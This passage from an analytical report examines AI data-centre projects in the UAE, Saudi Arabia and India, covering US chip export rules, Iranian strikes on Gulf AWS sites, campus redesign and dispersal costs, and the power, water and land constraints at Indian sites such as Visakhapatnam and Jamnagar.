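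The two governments reached a bargain in May 2025. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, and in return it would get access to advanced chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the investment as "matching", meaning that Emirati money for AI infrastructure at home comes with similar spending in America. (BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

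The agreement alone did not allow any chips to be exported. In June 2025, American officials had still not settled the security conditions or how to enforce the deal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Washington allowed some exports later that year, but companies had to apply for licences, which could take months.

The number of chips under discussion would have limited the pace of building. Arab News reports up to 500,000 NVIDIA chips a year for the campus, while Epoch AI says reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 a year. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE needs about 90,000 chips and the full gigawatt about 450,000, based on the IT power per chip calculated earlier for GB200 systems. Filling the full gigawatt at 100,000 chips a year would take about four and a half years.

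On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for many military and industrial goods. Most European countries are treated this way. For advanced chips, however, the rule keeps the licence requirement for the country as a whole and exempts only approved buyers:

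| Buyer in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Approved American companies and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Yes, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including unapproved state-owned ones | Yes |

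Khaleej Times' *US loosens export controls of some military items, AI chips* (2026) names Amazon, Apple and xAI among the approved American companies. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. For example, G42 could not use it to import chips for an Emirati bank that was not on the list. Separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply.

G42 and Core42 keep their exemption after 6 April 2027 only if they have become American companies by then or have successfully applied to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what counts as becoming an American company. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials have said that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors. The deadline falls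 about four months after the first 200 MW is due, so G42 cannot assume it can import chips for the rest of the gigawatt without licences.

### Objections to the chip exports

Critics worry that someone could smuggle chips to China, that Chinese users could rent them remotely, and that spies could steal AI models from the data centres. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner in the conflict with Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. Others object to building so much advanced computing outside the United States at all.

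The Commerce Department replies that the UAE has committed to preventing diversion and has an effective export control system. An American export control officer is stationed in the country. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, argues more broadly in Semafor that Washington has never managed to restrict technology and should use it to win over countries that might otherwise turn to China.

Smuggling is probably the easiest of these risks to control at a large campus. Chips in a few known buildings can be counted, and the American companies that rent them would notice if thousands disappeared. Model theft is harder to prevent. Researchers from CSIS toured a G42 data centre and found no evidence against the company's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* questions whether those standards will be enough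 to stop state-sponsored attackers in the UAE or the United States.

Sobolik has a good point about the timing of the July rule. The department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran as a reason for it, but that help is little evidence that a data centre is secure. The list of approved buyers is a real safeguard, but it does much more to control who may receive chips than what happens once they are running.

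A separate objection concerns the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

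The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. There is no public proof that the investment influenced the rule. Still, Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, which benefits directly from the rule, so Congress has good reason to ask for the records of how officials chose the approved buyers.

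### Saudi Arabia and Humain

According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, no other country in the Middle East has the UAE's new exemption, so Saudi buyers still depend on licences.

The main Saudi developer is Humain, which is backed by the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says its work is on schedule. The government's national target is 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, so Humain's plans would account for most of the 2034 target.

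Saudi data centres had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to Arab News. The figure includes all operators, and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Capacity was up from 68 MW in 2021, but only 27 MW higher than the 2025 figure. Reaching 3 GW by the end of 2030 would require adding more than 500 MW a year.

The projects with published dates are much smaller than the targets:

- **Oxagon.** Humain and the developer DataVolt plan to open 100 MW in 2028 at this industrial city on the Red Sea. The first phase would have 360 MW and the finished campus 1.5 GW. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of the initial capacity, starting in late 2027, which is slightly earlier than the date for the facility itself.
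- **Amazon.** The company plans up to 50 MW by 2028 in what the Saudis call their first AI Zone.
- **Microsoft.** Its cloud data centres in eastern Saudi Arabia were due to open to customers in November 2026. This is a general cloud service, and Microsoft has not presented it as a gigawatt AI site.

Together, the Oxagon and Amazon plans would provide 150 MW by 2028, about 2.5% of Humain's 6 GW.

Humain's funding is also far short of what its 6 GW target requires. In September 2026, it was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Epoch AI's prices, this would pay for about 66 MW of data centres with chips, or about 200 MW of buildings without them. The full 6 GW would cost roughly $230 billion, including chips. Humain can borrow against rental contracts and let tenants buy their own chips, but it first needs tenants willing to sign for many years.

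Electricity is probably a smaller obstacle at the national level. Saudi demand reached a record 77 GW in 2025, and companies are building around 24 GW of new generating capacity. Sayed A., an executive at the investment firm Graystone Capital, estimates that data centres will need an extra 2.5 to 5 GW of dependable supply by 2030. He thinks the constraint is local, because a large campus needs its own 380 kV substation and new transmission lines.

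Robin Mills, an energy consultant in Dubai, is less worried about this. He says the grid reaches all but some remote places, and that most data centres are near Riyadh, Dammam and Jeddah, where there are plenty of power plants. Both views can be true, since a city can have enough generation and still lack a substation that can deliver a gigawatt to one customer. Oxagon may be an exception, because Mills understands that it is meant to generate its own power. Its humid coastal air also makes evaporative cooling less effective, so it will probably need more electricity for cooling than a similar site inland.

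## The Iran war and the safety of Gulf data centres

Cheap energy and easy permits are worth much less if the data centre is within range of Iranian drones. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran hit an American data centre in the Gulf the next day. By November, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had not fully restored its sites there, and the UAE was reconsidering the design of its 5 GW campus.

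### The attacks since February

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that the zones can back each other up. Its UAE region has three. AWS (2026) reported that objects struck a data centre in one zone on 1 March at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts the attack before dawn, probably because AWS gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time. A second UAE zone lost power about 17 hours later. At almost the same time, a zone in Bahrain failed after a drone landed near one of its buildings, according to Fortune (2026).

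| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A strike sets fire to an AWS data centre in the UAE |
| 2 March | A second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone lose power |
| April | A second Bahrain zone fails, which takes the region offline |
| July | Satellite images show damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain |
| 13–21 November | Iran attacks Bahrain four times, with no confirmed damage to a data centre |

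Reports differ on when the later damage in Bahrain happened. The April date comes from an Amazon notice described in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Prensa Libre says the July images followed Iranian claims of a missile attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site "months later" and Iranian state media said it had been destroyed. These accounts are compatible if Iran attacked again in July, when the region had already been offline for about three months.

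The November attacks ended a lull that had lasted since September, according to Freedom Bunker's *Iran Hits Bahrain Again* (2026). Iran said it was aiming at American bases. The attack on 21 November set fire to a civilian industrial facility, which the Interior Ministry did not identify (Khaama Press' *Iran Attack Sets Fire at Civilian Industrial Facility in Bahrain* (2026)).

### Iran's threats

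In late March, the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 18 companies they might attack. EnterpriseAM reports that the list included G42 and several large American technology companies. Responsible Statecraft mentions a list of 29 targets, which may count individual sites rather than companies.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack, according to The Straits Times. Secrecy was unlikely to protect the campus for long, because its first buildings were visible from space by November 2025.

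The threats resumed in October, when Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that help AI companies involved in attacks on Iran. He told Gulf governments and funds to give such companies no money, land or energy.

In late November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened American-owned data centres if the war resumed (CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*). He also predicted a crash in the American stock market. Analysts consulted by CNN expected a sustained campaign to seriously harm Gulf economies but do little harm to the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

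Responsible Statecraft argues that Iran chose data centres because the American military uses the same cloud companies. It cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, helped to identify targets in Iran. But AWS has data centres on several continents, so software that runs on it does not necessarily run in the Gulf. Iran also had an economic motive. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) says that Iran is responding to military force by inflicting economic pain, and has also attacked refineries and tourist sites as part of this strategy.

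### How a strike puts a data centre out of action

At the first UAE site, the fire department shut off the grid supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Backup generators protect a site from a grid failure, but not when the authorities have to cut all power to the building.

The water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS also had to repair cooling and power equipment, and it could not send in staff until the buildings were safe.

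Loss of cooling alone can stop an AI data centre within minutes. Suppose a 140 kW rack weighs 1.4 tonnes and has the heat capacity of ordinary metal. Without cooling, its average temperature would rise by about 12°C a minute, and the chips would heat up faster. So a strike that hit only the chillers outside would still force the operator to shut the computers down.

The backup between zones failed too. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and it worked normally after the first strike. When the second zone failed, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, and customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. Customers had most of a day between the two UAE failures to copy their data abroad, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the strikes simultaneous. At first, AWS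 advised customers to use the other UAE zones, where extra demand was already causing delays.

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew as it learned more about the damage:

| Date in 2026 | Amazon's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Some data unrecoverable, and no completion date |

The April estimate comes from Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Little public detail is available for the months after 3 March, when AWS began sending updates directly to affected customers. Outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) marks the Bahrain failure as resolved on 21 April, but Amazon's September notice shows this is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain in September,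 and AWS had restored only five in each place. AWS still listed the UAE disruption as open in mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike.

Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that customers in the UAE permanently lost access to anything they had stored only in the first zone hit. Customers in Bahrain permanently lost whatever they had not moved before the AWS region there went offline in April. Most had moved their work by then, so the earlier warnings evidently helped.

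### Why an AI campus is a different target

For a company training AI models, the chips are harder to replace than the data. The one-trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit link could copy to another continent in about half an hour. A bank that uses a cloud site may instead fear losing its records more than the computers.

Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity, compared with Epoch AI's $37.9 billion. At these prices, one of the 100 MW buildings at Stargate UAE would cost about $4 billion to $5 billion once filled with chips. Amazon could move customers to Europe because it had servers available there, but an AI company that lost a gigawatt of capacity would struggle to rent a replacement.

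The campus's size offers some protection. The first gigawatt will probably occupy ten buildings, so a single drone would be unlikely to destroy much of it. But the buildings will probably share substations. A hit on the main transformers, which are slow to replace, could leave many undamaged computers without power for years unless the owner keeps spares.

The UAE can't count on shooting down every drone. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and easy to find on Google Maps.

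### The reported redesign of the Emirati campus

The Straits Times carried a Reuters report on the revised plan on 11 September 2026, based on six anonymous sources. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls for part of the network, and two sources said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains. Other proposals included interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

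The first gigawatt was to continue at its present site, with some added protection. These plans were not final, and Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI reported "good progress" on infrastructure but did not say whether the design would change.

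### What dispersal would cost

Suppose the UAE splits the remaining 4 GW into eight sites of 500 MW. The table uses the 300 MW transformers and 38 MW turbines from earlier sections, with one spare transformer per site and enough spare turbines to keep shortages below 14 hours a year.

| | One 4 GW site | Eight 500 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, including spares | 15 | 24 |
| Spare turbines, if the sites make their own power | 14 | 32 |
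| Capacity lost if one whole site fails | 4 GW | 0.5 GW |

The 18 extra turbines would cost about $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $150 billion that 4 GW of data centres would cost at Epoch AI's prices. Sites that use the national grid could share its spare plants and would need fewer extra turbines. The transformer gap may also be smaller in practice, because a 4 GW campus would probably have several substations, each with its own spare.

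Each of the eight sites would also need its own grid study and new power lines. This could take longer than connecting one campus, although the UAE's central planning should help.

Links between the chips are a smaller problem. Light takes about 1 millisecond to travel 200 km through fibre, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah. Users' requests could go to any site with a copy of the model. Training is harder to divide between sites, for the reasons given earlier, and the cables would also become targets.

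Dispersal makes air defence more expensive, because the UAE would have to protect eight places instead of one. It also offers little protection from attacks on the power plants and gas supplies that all the sites share. Building the halls underground would still leave cooling equipment or vents exposed at the surface, because a 500 MW data centre gives off about 500 MW of heat.

Simpler protection is much cheaper. Integrated Security Systems estimates that perimeter walls and armour for the servers would add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, or $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for the $30 billion first phase. The estimate does not cover interceptors or underground halls, and the company has an interest in it because it sells blast-resistant panels.

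### Has the Gulf lost its advantage?

Construction of more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has continued without widespread stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM. Khazna reports no fall in demand and has not changed its date for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Amazon and Microsoft are going ahead with their Gulf projects, and Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, says local investors have not lost confidence.

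Most of these projects began before the war, however, and half-finished buildings are expensive to abandon, so new commitments are a better test of confidence. In September, Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment by 2030, but only $2 billion of it was new, which would pay for 40 MW at $50 billion per gigawatt. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing there.

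The missing OpenAI lease is a more serious sign, but the war may not have caused it, since OpenAI has also pulled out of Stargate sites in other countries. Gok warns against treating the war as the main reason for the region's success or failure, and thinks finding enough customers may matter just as much.

Higher insurance costs could cancel out the savings from cheap energy. EnterpriseAM reports a sharp increase in these costs but gives no figure. For a 1 GW site worth $37.9 billion, an extra annual premium of 1% of its value would be $379 million, or $43 per MWh if the site ran at full power all year. That is probably more than a Gulf site saves on electricity. An owner that does not insure the site bears the risk itself.

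The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf, has also delayed some projects, although Gok attributes many of the delays to heavy worldwide demand for equipment. On 21 November, a projectile hit a tanker leaving the strait, and Freedom Bunker reports that the Guards were attacking ships there at a record pace. Developers can instead use the UAE's ports outside the strait or Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports, but the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have stepped up their attacks on Saudi Arabia.

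The first 200 MW will probably go ahead, since it is nearly finished and has state backing. The later gigawatts look doubtful. Foreign tenants can train their models in a safer country, so the Gulf governments would have to offer them lower prices or take on the war risk themselves. Asked in November about renewed strikes on Iran, President Trump said, "We will see what happens after the beginning of the year," by which time the first buildings at Stargate UAE should be opening.

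## India's data-centre projects and their power supply

India is beyond the range of most of the weapons that have hit Gulf data centres, and Rajshekhar (2026), in *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres*, counts the war among the reasons for the country's data-centre boom. Construction is also cheap. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts it at $6.5 million per megawatt in Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port on the east coast, and $9.2 million in Abu Dhabi. Electricity costs about 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Visakhapatnam and 6.5 cents in Abu Dhabi. For a 1 GW site, the saving on construction would cover the extra cost of electricity for more than 20 years.

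India's large data-centre projects are still mostly plans. Companies have announced several sites of a gigawatt or more, but the country's data centres had a combined capacity of only about 1.9 GW in the financial year ending in March 2026.

### Working capacity, construction and forecasts

The 1.9 GW is KPMG's running total, up from 1.5 GW a year earlier. It includes ordinary cloud and corporate data centres, and KPMG thinks owners could upgrade only 25% to 30% of it for AI. Other recent counts range from 1.2 GW to 2.2 GW, probably because some analysts include companies' private data centres and others count only space for rent.

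Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* lists 1.6 GW of capacity in operation at the end of 2025, 322 MW under construction and 8.3 GW planned. The operating total covers seven cities, led by Mumbai with 767 MW. The planned total probably covers the same cities and so leaves out the largest announced sites. Knight Frank ranks Hyderabad's planned 1.9 GW second, after Mumbai, but the projects around Visakhapatnam would exceed 1.9 GW, so they would rank above Hyderabad if they were counted.

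Much of the planned capacity is also at an early stage. In Mumbai, 1.5 GW has permits and power but no construction crews. Another 2.2 GW has land but lacks planning permits or a power allocation.

The government's forecasts have grown much faster than the buildings:

| Date of the official estimate | Expected data-centre demand in 2031–32 |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5.6 GW |
| March 2026 | 13.6 GW |
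| July 2026 | 26.3 GW |

The first estimate comes from the Ministry of Power's *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025), and the second from PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*. BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032* explains that the third adds up projects that developers have proposed to state authorities. Like the Texas queue, it counts proposals, and some companies may have proposed the same data centre to more than one state.

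Reaching 26.3 GW would mean adding more than 4 GW a year, about ten times what India added last year. KPMG's forecast of 7 to 7.5 GW by 2030 would still require three times last year's pace. Even that may be optimistic, since the pipeline KPMG cites, 4.5 GW over five years, would bring the total to only 6.4 GW in 2031. An executive at an AI company in Delhi told Rajshekhar that firms announcing 100 MW often build 10 MW and wait for customers before adding more.

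### Google's hub at Visakhapatnam

Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* describes a "gigawatt-scale" campus, subsea cables and new energy supplies, with spending from 2026 to 2030. Google's partners are the telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a data-centre venture of India's Adani Group.

The hub's three campuses have a planned total capacity of about 1 GW, according to Mint's *Google, AdaniConneX's data centres to use air cooling*. Rajshekhar puts the total at 2.5 GW, which may include later phases. Google does not publish the power capacity of individual sites (The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026)).

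At the prices used earlier, the $15 billion would not be enough to fill a gigawatt with computers. Construction would take $6.5 billion at KPMG's rate. The remaining $8.5 billion would buy computing equipment for about 330 MW, assuming Google spent nothing on cables or power plants. If its partners paid for the buildings, Google could equip nearly 580 MW. Google designs its own AI chips, which may cost it less than NVIDIA's, but a full gigawatt probably still needs more money than it has announced.

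Work began on 28 April 2026, and AdaniConneX expects the first phase to be ready 32 months later, in December 2028. The first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took half as long, counted from land clearing. In November 2026 the state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, promised an earlier date, 15 August 2028 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That is India's Independence Day, so it may be the date of a ceremony, and the builder's date is a safer guide to when the computers will run.

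UA.News' *Google and Adani build $15bn AI hub in India*, citing a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, says machines were clearing more than 260 acres at Tarluvada, the largest of the hub's three sites. The hub was therefore under construction in autumn 2026, but part of it was still at the ground-preparation stage.

### Reliance's projects and other large commitments

Reliance Industries, an Indian oil, telecoms and retail group, plans data centres on both of India's coasts, and reports often confuse the two projects. In the west, it is building at Jamnagar in Gujarat, where it runs a huge oil refinery. Knight Frank lists a campus of about 1 GW there, at an estimated cost of $20 billion to $30 billion. The firm says the first 120 MW is due in the second half of 2026 and that Reliance's own renewable energy business is to supply the power.

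Meta agreed in June 2026 to lease another data centre at Jamnagar. Reliance will build 168 MW within two years, with an option to expand, according to Business Standard's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*. Some reports call this the first phase of the campus, but its date is much later than the 120 MW building's, so the two are probably separate. Meta will pay the full cost of the data centre's energy and water (The New Indian Express' *Meta signs agreement with Reliance for AI-enabled data centre in India*).

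On the east coast, Digital Connexion, a joint venture between Reliance, the investment firm Brookfield and the American developer Digital Realty, plans a 1 GW campus on 400 acres at Visakhapatnam by 2030 for $11 billion. At the prices Epoch AI gives, that would cover the buildings but almost none of the computers, so tenants would probably supply their own. Rajshekhar also describes a 1 GW Reliance data centre at the village of Polipalli, northeast of Tarluvada. This may be the same project, in which case adding the two would count the same gigawatt twice.

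The other commitments are spread over more sites:

| Company | Commitment in Knight Frank's list | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion by 2029 | Across India |
| AdaniConneX | Expansion of its planned capacity from 2 GW to 5 GW | Across India |
| Tata Consultancy Services | About 1 GW, with $6.5 billion over five to seven years | Across India |
| NTT | 400 MW | Across India |

Amazon operates three availability zones in Hyderabad, where it has 46% of the working capacity. Microsoft planned to open a cloud region in the same city in 2026. The grid can supply these more easily than a gigawatt campus, because the companies can divide them among several locations.

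### How a large Indian site gets power

Most Indian customers buy electricity from a distribution company, or discom, usually owned by the state government. A discom buys power from many plants, runs the local wires and bills customers. This works well for an ordinary data centre. The head of a data-centre company in Bangalore told Rajshekhar that the grid could support many 100 MW sites, but that a single one-gigawatt site would require rebuilding part of the grid and buying power from several plants.

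Samir Saxena, head of the national grid operator, Grid India, expects large data centres to connect to the high-voltage transmission grid because lower-voltage lines may not be able to carry the load, according to The Indian Express' *Can India's power system keep up with the explosion in data centres?*. Central regulations let customers of 50 MW or more apply to connect directly to the interstate grid.

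A developer also has to choose who buys the electricity.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State discom | The discom buys and delivers the power | Other customers may share the cost of upgrades |
| Open access | The data centre contracts with a distant plant and pays to use the grid | Grid charges, and no output from a solar plant at night |
| Own distribution licence | The company buys power wholesale, as a discom would | It has to secure enough supply itself |
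| Own power plant | The company builds generation for the site | It needs land, fuel or batteries, and backup |

Open access can be expensive. Indian businesses usually pay more for electricity than it costs to supply, which keeps prices low for farmers and poorer households. A business that buys its power elsewhere generally pays the discom a surcharge to replace part of this subsidy, as well as a fee for using the lines. Several states exempt data centres from electricity duty and some grid charges, which lowers the developer's costs but leaves other customers or taxpayers to cover the lost revenue.

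Andhra Pradesh has granted a distribution licence for Google's data centre in Visakhapatnam. This lets Google choose which power plants supply it without waiting for a distribution company (discom) to negotiate contracts. But the licence does not provide new lines, and the site will still depend on the transmission grid unless someone builds a power plant nearby.

Telangana and Tamil Nadu keep data centres as customers of their electricity distribution companies (discoms) and offer them supplies from two separate sources. Telangana has also promised not to cut their power during shortages, so if the state runs short on a hot evening, it will have to cut power to homes and other businesses by more.

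### Transmission delays and the evening peak

India's electricity demand reached a record of about 271 GW in May 2026, according to *Preparing India's power grid for the data centre demand surge* (Kumar, 2026). S&P Global reports that the ministry expects peak demand of more than 380 GW in 2031–32. Even 26.3 GW of data centres would be about 7% of that, which is the basis of the government's claim that the country can absorb the demand. Ghanshyam Prasad, chair of the Central Electricity Authority, the national planning body, says the authority has already included the growth in its plans (Webindia123, *India's data-centre capacity may surge*, 2026).

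The national share is reassuring about the total number of power plants but is a poor guide to the situation in Visakhapatnam. The ministry's list of February 2025 included just 200 MW of data centres due in the city by 2031–32. Eighteen months later, Rajshekhar put the plans for the area at up to 6 GW. The ministry's 2025 answer mentioned transmission plans only for data centres in Navi Mumbai and in Shadnagar, near Hyderabad. Planners have therefore had little time to prepare transmission lines for what may become the country's largest cluster.

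India has also been building transmission lines more slowly than it planned. Knight Frank reports that companies completed 8,830 circuit-kilometres in the 2025 financial year, 42% less than the target. (One kilometre of line carrying two circuits counts as two circuit-kilometres.) In the first nine months of the next financial year they completed 6,961, against a full-year target of 15,382. At that rate, they would have missed that target by about 40%.

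ANI's *AI Data Centres to Boost Power Demand by 26.3 GW* (2026) puts the cost of the planned transmission expansion at 9.16 trillion rupees, or about $100 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Clearances may be a bigger difficulty than money. A developer can need up to 30 of them for land use, environment and security, and Knight Frank says they can extend a project by several months.

Lead times can still be short for a site in the right place. Song and colleagues give Mumbai a total lead time of two years, among the shortest in their list. That figure is a poor guide for a gigawatt site at Visakhapatnam, though, because Google says it will work with partners on new transmission lines there.

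The Central Electricity Authority was still revising its demand forecasts in April 2026, the month work began on Google's hub. According to Mint's *India's data centre electricity demand makes planners go back to drawing board*, the authority would also ask states and distribution companies to include data centres in their supply plans. The next national electricity plan is due by March 2027. If that plan shows that the hub needs another transmission line, only 21 months will remain to build it before the first phase is due.

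Data centres are likely to be harder to supply in the evening than in the afternoon. Kumar, who runs Chandigarh's electricity distribution company, says homes draw heavily in the evening and much less later at night, but a data centre draws about the same all day. So it would still need its full supply in the evening, when solar output disappears. Prasad says that "storage is not an issue" because companies are starting to build it, but the batteries have to be working before the data centres open.

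Saxena is more cautious than Prasad. He warns that data centres make "silent exits", switching to backup power when the grid has a fault, as they have in Virginia. A sudden loss of 1 to 1.5 GW of demand would disturb the Indian grid, and a single gigawatt campus could account for most of that. He wants large data centres to secure their own supply and reserves, and he says India's technical standards need to change before many of them connect.

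### How much solar and storage a constant gigawatt needs

A 1 GW data centre running at full power all day uses 24 GWh. If it gets all its electricity from solar panels and batteries, and the panels supply it directly for nine hours, the batteries must supply the other 15 GWh. Charging and discharging lose some energy, so the batteries need about 17 GWh from the panels, which brings total generation to 26 GWh a day.

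The number of panels then depends on the weather.

| Average output of the panels | Output per GW of panels in a day | Panels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, a very sunny place | 6.0 GWh | 4.4 GW |
| 22%, a reasonable Indian average | 5.3 GWh | 5.0 GW |
| 15%, a cloudy monsoon month | 3.6 GWh | 7.3 GW |

The middle row matches the Bangalore executive's estimate of 5 GW. At the prices used earlier in this reference, 5 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries would cost about $6.9 billion. With the same 10% yearly charge, the electricity would cost $78 per MWh, the same as KPMG's price for Visakhapatnam. Indian solar farms are often cheaper to build than this, so price is not the main obstacle.

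The monsoon is a bigger problem. At 15% of capacity, 5 GW of panels would supply only about 70% of the site's electricity, leaving an average gap of 300 MW. The developer could buy almost 50% more panels, add wind power, which is usually strong in India during the monsoon, or rely on the grid.

Such a solar farm needs so much land that putting it beside the data centre is almost impossible. At a typical four acres per megawatt, 5 GW of panels would cover 20,000 acres, while Google's three campuses have just over 600. The panels will probably be hundreds of miles away, in places such as Rajasthan. A 1 GW line can carry a steady supply to the data centre if the batteries are next to the panels. If they are at the data centre instead, the line has to carry several gigawatts around noon and nothing at night.

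Sponsors have announced much less than this example requires. Meta has agreed to support 925 MW of new solar and wind projects across several states. If these average a quarter of their maximum output, they will produce 2 TWh a year, more than the 1.5 TWh that 168 MW uses at full power. Meta could then claim to have matched the Jamnagar site's annual use. But the agreements do not include batteries, so on a windless night the electricity would have to come from other plants. Reliance has also promised renewable power for the site, and this supply could fill the gap if it includes enough storage.

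Google has promised clean generation and storage in Andhra Pradesh but has not said how much. It does not publish the site's power demand either, so outsiders cannot check whether the new supply will be enough.

By the same arithmetic, the government's plan to meet the 26.3 GW mainly from renewables looks ambitious. Meeting it with solar alone would require about 130 GW of panels and 450 GWh of batteries. India had 308 GW of renewable capacity in October 2026 and expects to reach about 500 GW by 2030, so data centres would need about two thirds of the increase. Wind and hydropower would reduce the number of panels needed, and many proposed data centres will never open, but other customers with growing demand also need some of the new supply.

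### Water and land

Visakhapatnam has water shortages every summer, and a weak monsoon in 2026 lowered its reservoir further. Google says it chose air cooling because its assessment found pressure on local water supplies. Mint reports that the three campuses will use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, but doesn't say over what period. Such a pool holds about 660,000 gallons, so if the figure is annual, the campuses will use less than about 1,800 gallons a day, roughly what six American households use.

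Residents therefore have little reason to fear that cooling at this hub will drain the reservoir, provided Google keeps to the design. They have more reason to worry about the other planned data centres, which may use different cooling systems.

Meta's data centre at Jamnagar will use desalinated seawater for cooling. If a 168 MW site evaporates water at the rate estimated earlier for a large American site, it needs about 1.6 million gallons a day. Desalinating that much takes less than 1 MW on average, or about 0.5% of the site's power.

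Land has caused more conflict at Visakhapatnam. One farmer told CBC that he had sold an acre for 1.7 million rupees (about $19,000) and that the plot had been his livelihood. In *Google defends $15 billion Vizag AI hub amid water concerns, protests*, Singh (2026) cites allegations by Tarluvada villagers that the government took back land without adequate notice. The state denies taking land by force and says it has compensated eligible residents and is building new housing for them.

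Campaigners want a pause on new data centres in Andhra Pradesh until the state publishes independent assessments. Three petitions before the National Green Tribunal, a court for environmental cases, challenge the existing assessments of the Google project as inadequate. Two of the campuses are close to a wildlife sanctuary where leopards live. A lawsuit in August failed to stop the work, but the tribunal could still impose conditions or delay part of it.

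### Serving users or training models

Google presents its Visakhapatnam hub mainly as a way to serve users. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes plans to spread AI applications and improve tools in Indian languages. The same computers could train models, but serving users benefits much more from the city's new subsea cables and the site's location in India.

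Privacy rules are probably a stronger reason than speed for companies to keep data in India. Some companies also want protection from foreign governments or from American suppliers that might cut them off. These advantages matter little for a frontier training run, which mainly needs a very large number of chips in one place.

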